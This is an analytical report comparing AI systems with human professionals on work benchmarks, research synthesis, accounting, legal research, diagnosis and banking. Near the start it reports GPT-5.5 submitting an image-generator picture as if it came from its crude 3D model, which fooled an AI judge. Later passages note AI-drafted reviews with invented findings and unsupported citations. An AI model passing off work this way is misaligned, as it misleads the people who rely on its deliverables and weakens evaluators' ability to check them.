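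One project shows how the AI judge could go wrong. GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce photorealistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good but came from an image generator, not from the 3D model, which was a crude, untextured shape. An evaluator could find this out only by opening the 3D model in the proper software, which the AI judge couldn't do reliably.

GDPval-AA also relies on AI judges, and it includes no human work. When Claude Opus 4.6 overtook GPT-5.2 on it, Brand and Burnham suggested that Opus 4.6 might exceed 74 per cent in an official GDPval test. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that AI judges comparing models reward the same qualities that make experts prefer a model's work to a colleague's.

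### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that avoids both human and AI judges where possible. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 specialists for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of digital work. In one task, the agent lays out a circuit board from a schematic, and in another it calculates legal fees from a billing register.

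The agent works on a virtual computer with the files and software it needs, for up to five hours in the published tests. A script then checks its output against a hidden reference from the expert. Most scripts begin with a condition that the work must meet. For example, a machining plan scores zero if the cutting tool would hit something, however good the rest is. If the plan meets that condition, the script measures how accurately it would cut the part. The agent passes a task when its work earns full marks.

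In June 2026 the best setup was GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which passed 24.0 per cent of the 152 public tasks. It passed 38 per cent of the easiest group, 23 per cent of a group chosen to cover every field, and none of the 38 hardest, of which no system passed more than one. Its average mark on the easiest group was 65 per cent, so it often did much of the work but made at least one mistake. Claude Fable 5 passed 22 per cent overall but was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on freelance projects.

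Sun's team also found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and concluded that it mainly lacked specialist knowledge. The model tended to write an improvised script where a professional would have used the proper design or analysis program.

Scores are higher in a newer edition, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9 per cent, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 43.4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6. The edition has 122 public tasks, so only about four tasks separate the top four systems, and their order means little. The selection of tasks also changed, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 24 per cent reflects better systems.

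Neither edition includes a human score. The specialist who supplied a project passes by definition, because the hidden reference is their own work, but another specialist might well fail some checks. The best AI system's pass rate of 46 per cent therefore doesn't mean that professionals are twice as good.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
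| Work | Mostly documents, slides and spreadsheets | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D projects | Technical and professional workflows |
| Human working time | About 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| Condition for success | Experts prefer the AI's work or call a tie | Evaluators find it as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | Full marks from a script |
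| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Newest best score | About 74% | 15.8% | 45.9%, on a different selection of tasks |

One explanation is that GDPval gives the AI nearly everything it needs to know. Graders rated 89 per cent of its tasks as well specified. Patwardhan's team tested how much this helped by cutting the requests to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. People often have to work out the context themselves in real jobs, so GDPval probably overstates how well AI would do a whole job.

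Supplied context can't explain the low scores on freelance projects, however, because the Remote Labor Index also provides all the relevant material. APEX-Agents, a benchmark by the company Mercor, is a better test of this explanation because AI has to find the useful files among unrelated ones. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and law and take people about two hours. According to Brand and Burnham, the best model scored 30 per cent on it in February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74. But Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the unrelated files may account for only some of the difference.

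All these tests also require finished work in one attempt. An agent can't show the client a draft or ask which of two readings of the brief is right. This hurts agents more on large projects, where one wrong assumption at the start can ruin the whole result and a freelancer would normally have a client to ask. A client might also have sent some of the rejected work back for a small correction. At the same time, none of the scores measure how well an AI system would find out what a client really wants, which is a large part of many professional jobs.

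The standard of success matters most for Agents' Last Exam. A script that requires full marks rejects work that is nearly right, while an expert comparing two documents may prefer the one with fewer faults. But judging whether work is acceptable can be more lenient than comparing it with a professional's. On GDPval, graders who re-examined GPT-5's losses found about 70 per cent of them at least acceptable. If acceptability had been the only test, GPT-5 would have passed about 80 per cent of the time instead of 39 per cent.

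Whether AI agents succeed at freelance projects seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the standard required or the project's length. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and testing a game, which a skilled person does quickly. Agents do worst when they have to look at, listen to or operate what they have made. Such work is common among the index's Upwork projects and rare in GDPval.

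Some benchmarks have low scores because their makers look for work that AI can't yet do. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) reports a best score of 12 per cent on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance. The benchmark has 206 tasks, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard. Such a test shows that there is much that AI systems still can't do, but without human scores it can't show how far they are behind specialists.

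### What these results are worth to an employer

An employer who can't tell in advance which deliverables are sound has to check them all. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of doing so. In their simplest scenario an expert tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the job personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the AI's working time, R the time for the review, H the time the expert would need alone, and w the chance that the AI's work is good enough.

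On the 220 public tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took only four or five minutes, about 90 times as fast as an expert. But its win rate was 39 per cent, so if an expert reviewed each output and redid the task when the output fell short, the average time was about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 per cent, would have slowed the expert down.

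If w rises to 74 per cent and nothing else changes, the expected time falls to about 220 minutes and work goes 1.8 times as fast. If the AI's work were always good enough, work would go 3.6 times as fast, with reviewing taking nearly all the time. These figures are calculated from grading times, not observed in people at their jobs, and they leave out the harm from a catastrophic error that the reviewer misses.

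The same calculation is less favorable to AI for freelance projects. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and succeeded on about one in six. If a client paid the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, not counting the cost of checking the failures. Human freelancers were paid an average of $633 per project.

Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would change professional jobs rather than replace them. Professionals would spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

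### Which professionals AI has beaten

On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro usually does better than an experienced professional on a single, well-described task. OpenAI chose the professionals for their experience, promotions and recognition at work, which suggests that they were better than the average member of their occupation. But it selected them by CV and interview, without measuring how good their work was, and each task compares the AI's work with only one professional's deliverable.

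If we count each tie as half a win, GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate is 67 per cent. In the simple model of expert skill used earlier, that would place it at about the 78th percentile of these professionals and give it a 13 per cent chance of beating one at the 99th percentile.

The 358 freelancers whom Mazeika's team recruited for the Remote Labor Index were also experienced. On average, they had completed 89 earlier jobs and worked 2,341 hours on Upwork, for total earnings of $23,364. That is about $10 an hour, less than leading designers or animators charge. So an AI system that fails to match them falls short of a standard well below the top of the field.

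None of these tests selected people for being ranked among the best by their own profession. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that GDPval could stay useful as models improve if its human deliverables were replaced with work from stronger models. That would help rank new models, but comparing them with top performers would require replacing the deliverables with better human work.

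## Do AI systems find and combine research better than expert reviewers?

Research synthesis means finding, appraising and combining existing studies to answer a question. Finding the studies is a large part of the job, whereas most GDPval tasks come with the material the worker needs. AI systems already beat graduate-level researchers at some steps, such as deciding which studies to include, but they are much less reliable at writing up a complete review. Few researchers have compared them with the best human reviewers.

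### The steps of a systematic review

The strictest kind of research synthesis is the systematic review, in which a team tries to find every study that bears on a question and documents each decision. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* describes the usual process in medicine. The team chooses a precise question and searches for studies. Two or three researchers then screen the titles and abstracts, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and read the promising papers in full. They collect data from the papers they keep, check each study for flaws that could have distorted its result, and combine the findings.

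This typically takes 10 to 14 months. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, a leading producer of such reviews, told the magazine that the current process is "not sustainable". According to *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, 23 per cent of reviews can also become outdated within two years because they lack new evidence. A system that updated reviews quickly could therefore be useful even if it were no more accurate than people.

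### How a deep research system works

A deep research system is an agent that answers a question by searching many sources and writing a report with citations. Two early systems have detailed public designs. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built PaperQA2, and a team led by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar.

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how PaperQA2 works. The agent turns a question into keywords, finds candidate papers and splits their text into chunks. It ranks the chunks by their similarity to the question, and a language model summarises the top 30 and scores their relevance. The agent can also follow citations from a useful paper to others, or search again with different keywords. It writes its answer from the highest-scoring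 summaries. When the team made the system follow a fixed sequence of steps instead, its accuracy fell, probably because it could no longer revise a poor search.

OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) draws on 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages of 250 words. It retrieves the 100 passages closest to the question, adds results from a keyword search and a web search, and reranks them all with a second network. A language model then drafts an answer and writes up to three criticisms of the draft. If a criticism concerns missing information, the system searches again before it rewrites. The model then looks for claims that need a source but have none, and adds citations from the retrieved passages. A citation added this way may support the claim even though the model didn't draw the claim from that passage.

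PaperQA2 and OpenScholar both look for enough material to write a good answer, whereas a systematic review needs every eligible study, however obscure. PaperQA2 used an average of 14.5 papers per question, and OpenScholar's ranking favours frequently cited papers. A deep research report can therefore be accurate and well cited but still omit studies that a systematic review needs. OpenScholar also has access to only the abstract of a paywalled paper, while a university researcher can read the full text if their library subscribes.

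### Searching

Skarlinski's team tested literature search with 248 multiple-choice questions about recent biology papers. Each answer appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the scientific literature. The human participants were nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. They had about a week and could use any online tools and their institutions' journal subscriptions. They were paid $3 to $12 per question as an incentive to answer correctly.

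PaperQA2 answered 66.0 per cent of all questions correctly and the young biologists 67.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But PaperQA2 declined to answer more often, and 85.2 per cent of the answers it gave were right, compared with 73.8 per cent for the biologists. It therefore gave about 11 wrong answers for every 100 questions, against their 24 or so. The 2024 claim of "superhuman" search meant that the system found as much as young biologists did and was better at declining to answer when it hadn't found the answer.

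The test required one fact from one paper, so it didn't measure whether a system can find every study on a topic. That is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of the studies. Elicit, which sells a systematic-review tool, claims that its search finds 95 per cent of the relevant papers, but this is the company's own figure.

### Screening

Screeners can mistakenly reject eligible studies or keep ineligible ones. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies they keep, and specificity is the share of ineligible studies they reject. A screener who keeps everything has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero.

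*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduces an AI workflow called otto-SR and reports the largest comparison with people. On 32,357 citations from five published reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7 per cent and a specificity of 97.9 per cent. Graduate-level researchers, working in pairs as reviewers normally do, scored 81.7 and 98.1 per cent.

One review in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* gives a sense of what these rates mean. It started with 3,966 records, of which 20 were eligible:

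| | Eligible studies kept | Eligible studies missed | Ineligible studies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At otto-SR's rates | 19 | 1 | 83 |
| At the researchers' rates | 16 | 4 | 75 |

The eight extra ineligible studies cost somebody a few hours of reading. A missed study is worse, because nobody will look at it again.

How much harm it does depends on the study. A common way to combine trials gives each one a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved its result. If y is the effect a trial found,

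combined effect = Σ(y/s²) / Σ(1/s²), with a standard error of 1/√Σ(1/s²).

Suppose the screeners keep three trials, in which a drug reduced the death rate by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, each with a standard error of 2. The combined reduction is 3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 5.3, so the review concludes that the drug saves lives. But the screeners missed a fourth trial, four times as large as each of the others, which found no effect, with a standard error of 1. With that trial included, the reduction falls to 1.3 points and the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.8, so the review can no longer rule out that the drug does nothing.

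Cao's team also used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. From 146,276 citations, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the 50 additional studies may be newer than those reviews, but the 2025 version of the paper reports that the original reviewers probably missed a median of two studies per review. The new data made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and removed its significance in one.

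Cao's team has given different accounts of how much of this the AI did alone. On the project's website, otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* claims that AI can "autonomously conduct and update" reviews "with superhuman performance". In the workflow shown there, however, a user uploads the citations, so someone has already done the search. The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* drops both phrases and adds that two people checked the output before the team combined the results. The Cochrane result is therefore good evidence for AI with human checking. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the tool was not publicly available in 2026, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the test.

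The size of otto-SR's lead also depends on how well people screen, and estimates of that vary. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which 280 participants on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform made 24,942 decisions. If two such people worked independently and kept every study that either selected, they would miss about 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7 per cent. Elicit reports a similar result for human pairs who screen full papers, with a sensitivity of 98 per cent, slightly better than otto-SR's, but the pairs in Cao's study missed 18 per cent. Pairs can do much worse than the calculation suggests because a confusing abstract may mislead both people, and they may settle a disagreement the wrong way. It is unclear whether otto-SR would beat an experienced, careful pair.

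Other AI systems do worse. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested models on titles and abstracts from five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90 per cent of eligible studies, but Qwen 2.5 kept as few as 77 per cent. For *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a 2026 review, the team ran open models on its own computers. Llama 3.3 kept 67.5 per cent of eligible studies and Llama 4 Scout kept 80 per cent, and the team concluded that neither was accurate enough to exclude studies by itself. These results show that a buyer has to test the particular system, but they don't show that AI in general screens badly, because all of these models are older or smaller than the current frontier models.

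### Extracting data

After screening, reviewers copy out each study's details and results, such as how many people it enrolled and how many died. On 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR was right 93.1 per cent of the time and the graduate-level researchers 79.7 per cent, so the researchers made nearly three times as many mistakes. The answer key was reasonably strong, because adjudicators had checked the original reviews' data without knowing where it came from.

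A few wrong numbers can matter more than many wrong descriptions. If a system reads a standard error as 0.5 instead of 1, the formula above gives that trial four times its proper weight. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on one set of papers from 84.4 to 96.3 per cent by changing their method. They still concluded that GPT-4o could help a human reviewer extract text but couldn't replace one for extracting numbers.

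Many of the other published results are weak evidence either way. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* notes that most studies tested a single model, used small datasets or ran the extraction only once, and that several let language models grade their own output.

### Appraising the quality of studies

Otto-SR also judged the risk of bias in 345 studies. Cao's team measured how closely it agreed with the adjudicated judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.95 on a checklist for observational studies, but only 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. No human group did the same task for comparison.

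A newer experiment did compare models with human reviewers. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports on a preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 language models three clinical trial papers in which researchers had planted flaws for a 2008 study, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The 607 human reviewers in that study caught 27 per cent of the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96 per cent, and the weakest model caught more than half.

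The comparison exaggerates the difference. Nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every flaw, so many may have stopped once they found a good reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models also had current guidelines for running trials to draw on. Their training data could have covered the 2008 papers too, but the best result was just as high, up to 99 per cent, on 58 trials published in 2026.

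Reviewers need to find real flaws without raising false ones, which can lead them to reject sound studies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured both skills by asking 45 scientists to judge reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The three AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their criticisms were less often correct.

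The study is one of the few that compare AI with the best person available and not just a typical one. Scientists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's for nearly half of the 82 papers, and judged the human's review better for the rest. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the combined quality of the individual criticisms. The study picked the top-rated reviewer from the few who had reviewed each paper, so that reviewer isn't necessarily among the best in the field. GPT-5.2 is also about a year old.

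Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard got a more one-sided result. They run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before authors send them to a journal. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that they took 134 of these reviews and had Claude Opus review the same papers. An AI judge preferred Claude's review every time. Three former editors of leading journals ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred Claude's review 87 per cent of the time, or in about 26 of 30 verdicts if each editor ranked every pair. With so few papers, the margin of error is wide. King said that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, so bias towards their own service is unlikely to explain the result.

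These studies concern peer review, where the reviewer looks for anything wrong with a paper. In a systematic review, the appraiser also has to decide how much each flaw could have changed the result and how much to rely on the study. Professional appraisers may disagree about these judgments even when they agree on the flaws.

### Combining results and writing the review

Once the data are correct, combining them is arithmetic, which software has done for decades. It is harder to explain what the combined evidence means, including why studies disagree.

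Skarlinski's team tested part of this question by having PaperQA2 look for contradictions between papers. Experts who saw its reasoning agreed with 70 per cent of the contradictions it reported. The team worried that the reasoning had swayed the experts, so it gave experts the same passages without the reasoning. Pairs of experts then agreed with each other on 75.5 per cent of the claims, but with PaperQA2 on only 60.4 per cent. The team suspected that PaperQA2 disagreed with the experts mainly because it was overconfident.

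For short answers, graders have often preferred AI's writing to that of young scientists. Asai's team had PhD students and postdoctoral researchers write 108 answers to research questions in their fields, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen scientists compared these with OpenScholar's answers. They preferred the version that used GPT-4o 70 per cent of the time, and the version that used the team's own small model 51 per cent of the time. The paper's summary doesn't list ties separately. They preferred GPT-4o's answers without OpenScholar's search only about 32 per cent of the time.

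OpenScholar's answers averaged 1,447 words in one version and 706 in the other, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*. The paper attributes the preference for OpenScholar's answers mainly to their greater breadth and depth of information. A scientist who had a day instead of an hour might have covered as much. The team published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in February 2026, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that they think such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

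Complete reviews are a much harder test. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (Zou, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that screened papers and drafted reviews on two questions about liver disease that people had already reviewed. In screening, the system kept 93 per cent of eligible studies for the first question and 86 per cent for the second. Screening took it about 3 hours and 2 hours, compared with the team's estimates of 62 and 30 hours for people. The margins of error for the percentages were wide (66 to 100 per cent for the first question) because very few studies were eligible.

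The drafts were poor where accuracy mattered most. Zou's team generated ten for each question, and another language model scored them against PRISMA, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews. The introductions earned about 91 per cent of the marks, but the results sections only 68 and 75 per cent. The results sections contained wrong sample sizes, effects and confidence intervals, left out important outcomes, and in several cases reported plausible but invented findings, which the discussion sections then interpreted. Extra software for reading tables and figures didn't help.

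Zou's team used OpenAI models on a secure university platform, not the strongest public models, so a frontier model might write a much better draft. But the study shows why high scores on separate steps don't guarantee a good review. If a system gets 93 per cent of data points right and a review needs 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.93^50, or about 3 per cent, if the errors are independent. A human team as accurate as Cao's researchers would do even worse without checking, so reviewers normally extract data twice and compare the results.

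### Wrong citations and errors that readers miss

Language models without a search tool often invent sources. Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o did so in 78 to 90 per cent of cases when they asked it for recent literature. Search largely solves this problem because the system can cite papers it has retrieved, but a real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it.

Skarlinski's team measured how often this happens. They had PaperQA2 write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes and compared them with the Wikipedia articles on the same genes. Experts checked 375 statements without knowing which article each came from. In the AI's articles, 13.5 per cent of statements had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 24.9 per cent in Wikipedia. Another 3.5 per cent of the AI's statements had no citation, compared with 13.6 per cent of Wikipedia's. The AI clearly did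 better but still made many citation errors, and Wikipedia is a modest standard for a claim of superhuman synthesis because anyone can edit it.

Readers have trouble catching such errors. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) calls this a "catch 22" because judging a literature review takes knowledge of the field, which the reader hoped to get from the review. Human reviews have the same problem, but a reader can usually tell a careless human author from a careful one by the writing, whereas an AI system writes just as fluently when it has invented a result. The paper also found no standard framework for evaluating AI-written reviews.

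### An anonymous sketchbook from 1808

In November 2026 a historian reported that an AI system had solved a research problem outside medicine that he had worked on for years without success. Yale's Beinecke Library owns an album of 34 drawings and watercolours of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William on Lake Superior and back. Nobody knew who had made them, and hundreds of boats and canoes travelled that route every year.

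Mark Humphries, who teaches at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, came across the album in 2022 and spent many hours looking for the artist. He gave images of it to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. According to Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric*, his request also mentioned two men he wondered about, Kendall and Berczy, but neither was the answer. After 22 minutes, the model named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat and British officer who spent most of 1808 in Canada.

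The model also found a way to check the attribution. A footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis about refugees from the French Revolution mentioned Chabot's diary, and the model worked out where to get copies on microfilm, which Humphries ordered. iXBT's *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) reports that the diary's handwriting matched the album's captions, and that its route and dates fitted the drawings. In the entry for 18 June 1808, Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch, and he described the same view of Fort St Joseph that appears in the album.

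This is strong evidence, but only one specialist, the person who set the task, has confirmed it. On 29 November, iXBT reported that Yale's catalogue still listed the artist as unknown and that nobody had published an independent check. The identification could still be wrong, although the diary entry makes that unlikely.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* quotes Humphries as saying that a human would be unlikely to replicate what the model did. The model seems to have succeeded because it searched widely, not because it understood the fur trade better. 24tv.ua's *Найновіша модель OpenAI за 20 хвилин знайшла автора таємничого альбому 1808 року* explains that the thesis's author knew about the diary, but historians of Canada and the fur trade don't usually read work on French refugees. Humphries thinks the models aren't ready for deep historical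 interpretation, and writing up the find took him about three working days.

A single success also doesn't establish how often the model succeeds. Humphries had tried it on other questions about the fur trade, and on some it offered only cautious guesses about authorship. When he gave the sketchbook to another AI model, Fable 5.2, it named the same man in about 35 minutes but missed the diary. Without the diary, the answer would have been little more than a good guess.

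### Who is ahead at each step

Most of the people in these studies were young researchers or ordinary reviewers. The main exceptions are the researchers who wrote the 12 Cochrane reviews and the top-rated reviewers of the *Nature* papers. The Cochrane comparison is more impressive for AI because the Cochrane researchers worked to high standards and had months to finish. However, they didn't have a second team checking their work for missed studies, while otto-SR's output did.

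| Step | Who is ahead | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Not tested; people chose the questions | None |
| Searching | Level on correct answers, AI ahead on avoiding wrong ones; AI much faster | PhD students and PhD holders |
| Screening | The best AI workflow, unless the human pair is unusually accurate | Graduate-level researchers; Cochrane authors, with people checking the AI |
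| Extracting data | AI on average, though people still need to check the numbers | Graduate-level researchers |
| Appraising studies | AI at finding flaws, people at avoiding false criticisms | Ordinary journal reviewers; the top-rated reviewer of each paper |
| Combining results | No direct comparison; experts agreed more with each other than with AI about contradictions | Biology experts |
| Writing short answers | AI | PhD students and postdoctoral researchers with an hour per answer |
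| Writing a complete review | People, in the one study of full drafts, which didn't use frontier models | Authors of published reviews |

None of these studies was a blind comparison in which experienced methodologists judged complete reviews by a frontier model and a leading human team. Cochrane would be well placed to run such a test, since its review teams could write new reviews while an AI system worked on the same questions, without either seeing the other's answer.

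## Do AI systems analyse companies, data and legal questions better than the best analysts?

An analyst has to reach a conclusion about a particular company, client, patient or dataset, which takes more than finding and combining published studies. On short, well-defined questions, AI systems have already scored higher than practising accountants, lawyers and general physicians. But in a data-science competition, the best human teams, which could use AI, finished well ahead of AI systems working alone.

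### Accounting

In October 2026 news sites reported that AI now gets perfect marks on accounting tasks where the average accountant scores 37 per cent. The claim comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI models. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants and gave them simplified tasks from its own benchmark, *APEX-Accounting* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* adds that all 12 were licensed Certified Public Accountants with an average of 5.5 years' experience, so they may have been more experienced than "junior" suggests.

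The accountants worked without AI on four month-end scenarios from real company records. They had to find details in documents, pick out the right figures, calculate the results and put them in a table. Their accuracy ranged from zero to about 90 per cent, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The AI lead is recent. GPT-4o scored close to zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69 per cent.

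The marks depended on correct figures, so fluent writing doesn't explain Claude's lead. Claude also beat the best of the 12, but the best of 12 people drawn at random from a profession is on average only at about the 92nd percentile. Because Claude's score was perfect, a top accountant could have tied with it on these tasks but not beaten it, so the scores don't show how far apart the two are.

Accountants' work normally goes to a colleague for review, which catches some mistakes. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, leaves out a human score because the share of people who pass could vary greatly with their experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. The 37 per cent figure therefore describes these 12 people working alone, not accountants in general. Mercor also warns that it chose tasks that suit AI, and that the study didn't cover talking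 to clients or working with colleagues.

Claude is much cheaper than human accountants, but reports disagree on how much cheaper. Asianet Newsable reports that completing "one benchmark" costs $10.35 for an accountant and $0.21 for Claude, while Amar Ujala's Hindi report *एआई ने दिखाया कमाल* gives the same amounts for each grading criterion. The amounts make more sense per criterion, since an accountant paid $10.35 for even a half-hour attempt would earn only about $21 an hour. At these amounts, accountants cost 49 times as much as Claude, but Mercor's own summary of the study puts the ratio at ten. None of these figures includes the cost of checking Claude's work.

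Business Standard's *KPMG finds AI agents ask better questions than human auditors in trial* describes an experiment in which more than 100 AI agents examined the accounts of a company in Britain's FTSE 250 index, while accountants at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, carried out the normal audit. Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that the agents asked "better questions" in some cases and went much deeper in several. An auditor had to step in when an agent failed to match a set of regulations with the company's documents. Staff also set the agents' objectives, told them about the business and challenged their conclusions.

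The KPMG experiment is closer to real work than Mercor's test, but it is weaker evidence about who is better. It covered one company, the judgement came from a firm that plans to sell AI-based audits, and there is no published count of what each side found or missed.

Noticing what the client hasn't asked about is also part of an accountant's job. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose the exemption around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through. A grader who checked only the answer to Anna's question would have given the agent full marks.

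### Legal research

Lawyers had more realistic conditions in a late-2025 test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Kahn (2025) reports in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* that they could use digital legal search tools while answering research questions. Their median score was 69 per cent. ChatGPT scored 74 per cent, and three specialist legal products, Midpage, Alexi and Counsel Stack, scored 76, 77 and 78 per cent.

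The scores combined accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness. ChatGPT was the most accurate system on many types of question but came last among the four AI products overall because it lost marks on the other two criteria. It still beat the lawyers on all three criteria, so the AI products' lead doesn't depend on presentation alone.

The AI products scored between five and nine points higher than a typical lawyer, so a leading legal researcher could easily score above all of them. Vals also left out several widely used legal tools, including Harvey and CoCounsel, and ChatGPT was the only general-purpose frontier model in the test. Newer models would probably do better, so AI likely still beats the typical lawyer at this task.

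Chris Kercher, a litigator at the American firm Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024, "writes better than most of my associates", the firm's junior lawyers. Kercher thought it still takes experience to tell whether an argument will work in front of a particular judge or jury, a skill that a research test doesn't measure.

### Diagnosis of difficult cases

AI's largest lead over professionals is in the medical diagnosis study mentioned earlier, in which a Microsoft system beat generalist physicians by at least 60 percentage points. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the cases used in the study because they are unusually hard to diagnose. The result comes from a preprint by Microsoft's own researchers (Nori et al., 2025), as Margondai and colleagues point out.

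Each case has a known diagnosis, so a wrong answer would get no credit, however well written. The gap is also too large to be due to chance. But the study didn't test specialists, and the physicians couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague. Its cases are also very unlike those in a normal clinic, where most patients have common conditions and the doctor has to recognise the few who don't.

The AI models tested date from 2025, so current systems may well do better on the same cases. That would widen AI's lead over generalists, but it wouldn't show how AI compares with specialists.

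### Equity analysis and banking

Equity analysts study companies to advise investors on their shares. CFA Institute's *Outperformed by AI* (2025) describes a study by Michael Schopf, a portfolio manager, who had six AI models list the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of three companies: Deutsche Telekom, the Japanese drug maker Daiichi Sankyo and the American shipping company Kirby. He compared the results with the consensus of professional analysts. With detailed prompts, some of the models gave more specific and in-depth analyses than the analysts did and raised risks the analysts had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 in its deep research mode did best, followed by OpenAI's o1 Pro.

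Schopf picked the stock with the most positive ratings in each region, to see whether AI would find weaknesses where people saw only strengths. But almost any list of risks would add something to the consensus on such a popular stock. Whether the extra risks mattered would have become clear only later, from the companies' profits and share prices. The study's six criteria included structure, plausibility, specificity and depth, and a thorough analysis can score well on these even if it turns out to be wrong.

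The AI models' results also depended partly on a professional's knowledge of what a good analysis should contain, since detailed prompts improved those results by up to 40 per cent. Current models are much stronger than the six in the study, but repeating it with the same criteria still wouldn't show that AI picks better investments than a leading analyst.

Newer tests in finance use much longer tasks. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports on BankerToolBench, for which bankers from firms such as Goldman Sachs and Lazard designed 100 tasks that take a person five hours on average. The bankers judged none of the AI outputs ready to send to a client. They thought 13 per cent needed light edits, 41 per cent needed a major rework and 27 per cent were unusable. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, produced acceptable work on 16 per cent of the tasks.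 The benchmark has no score for junior bankers, whose drafts senior colleagues also correct before a client sees them.

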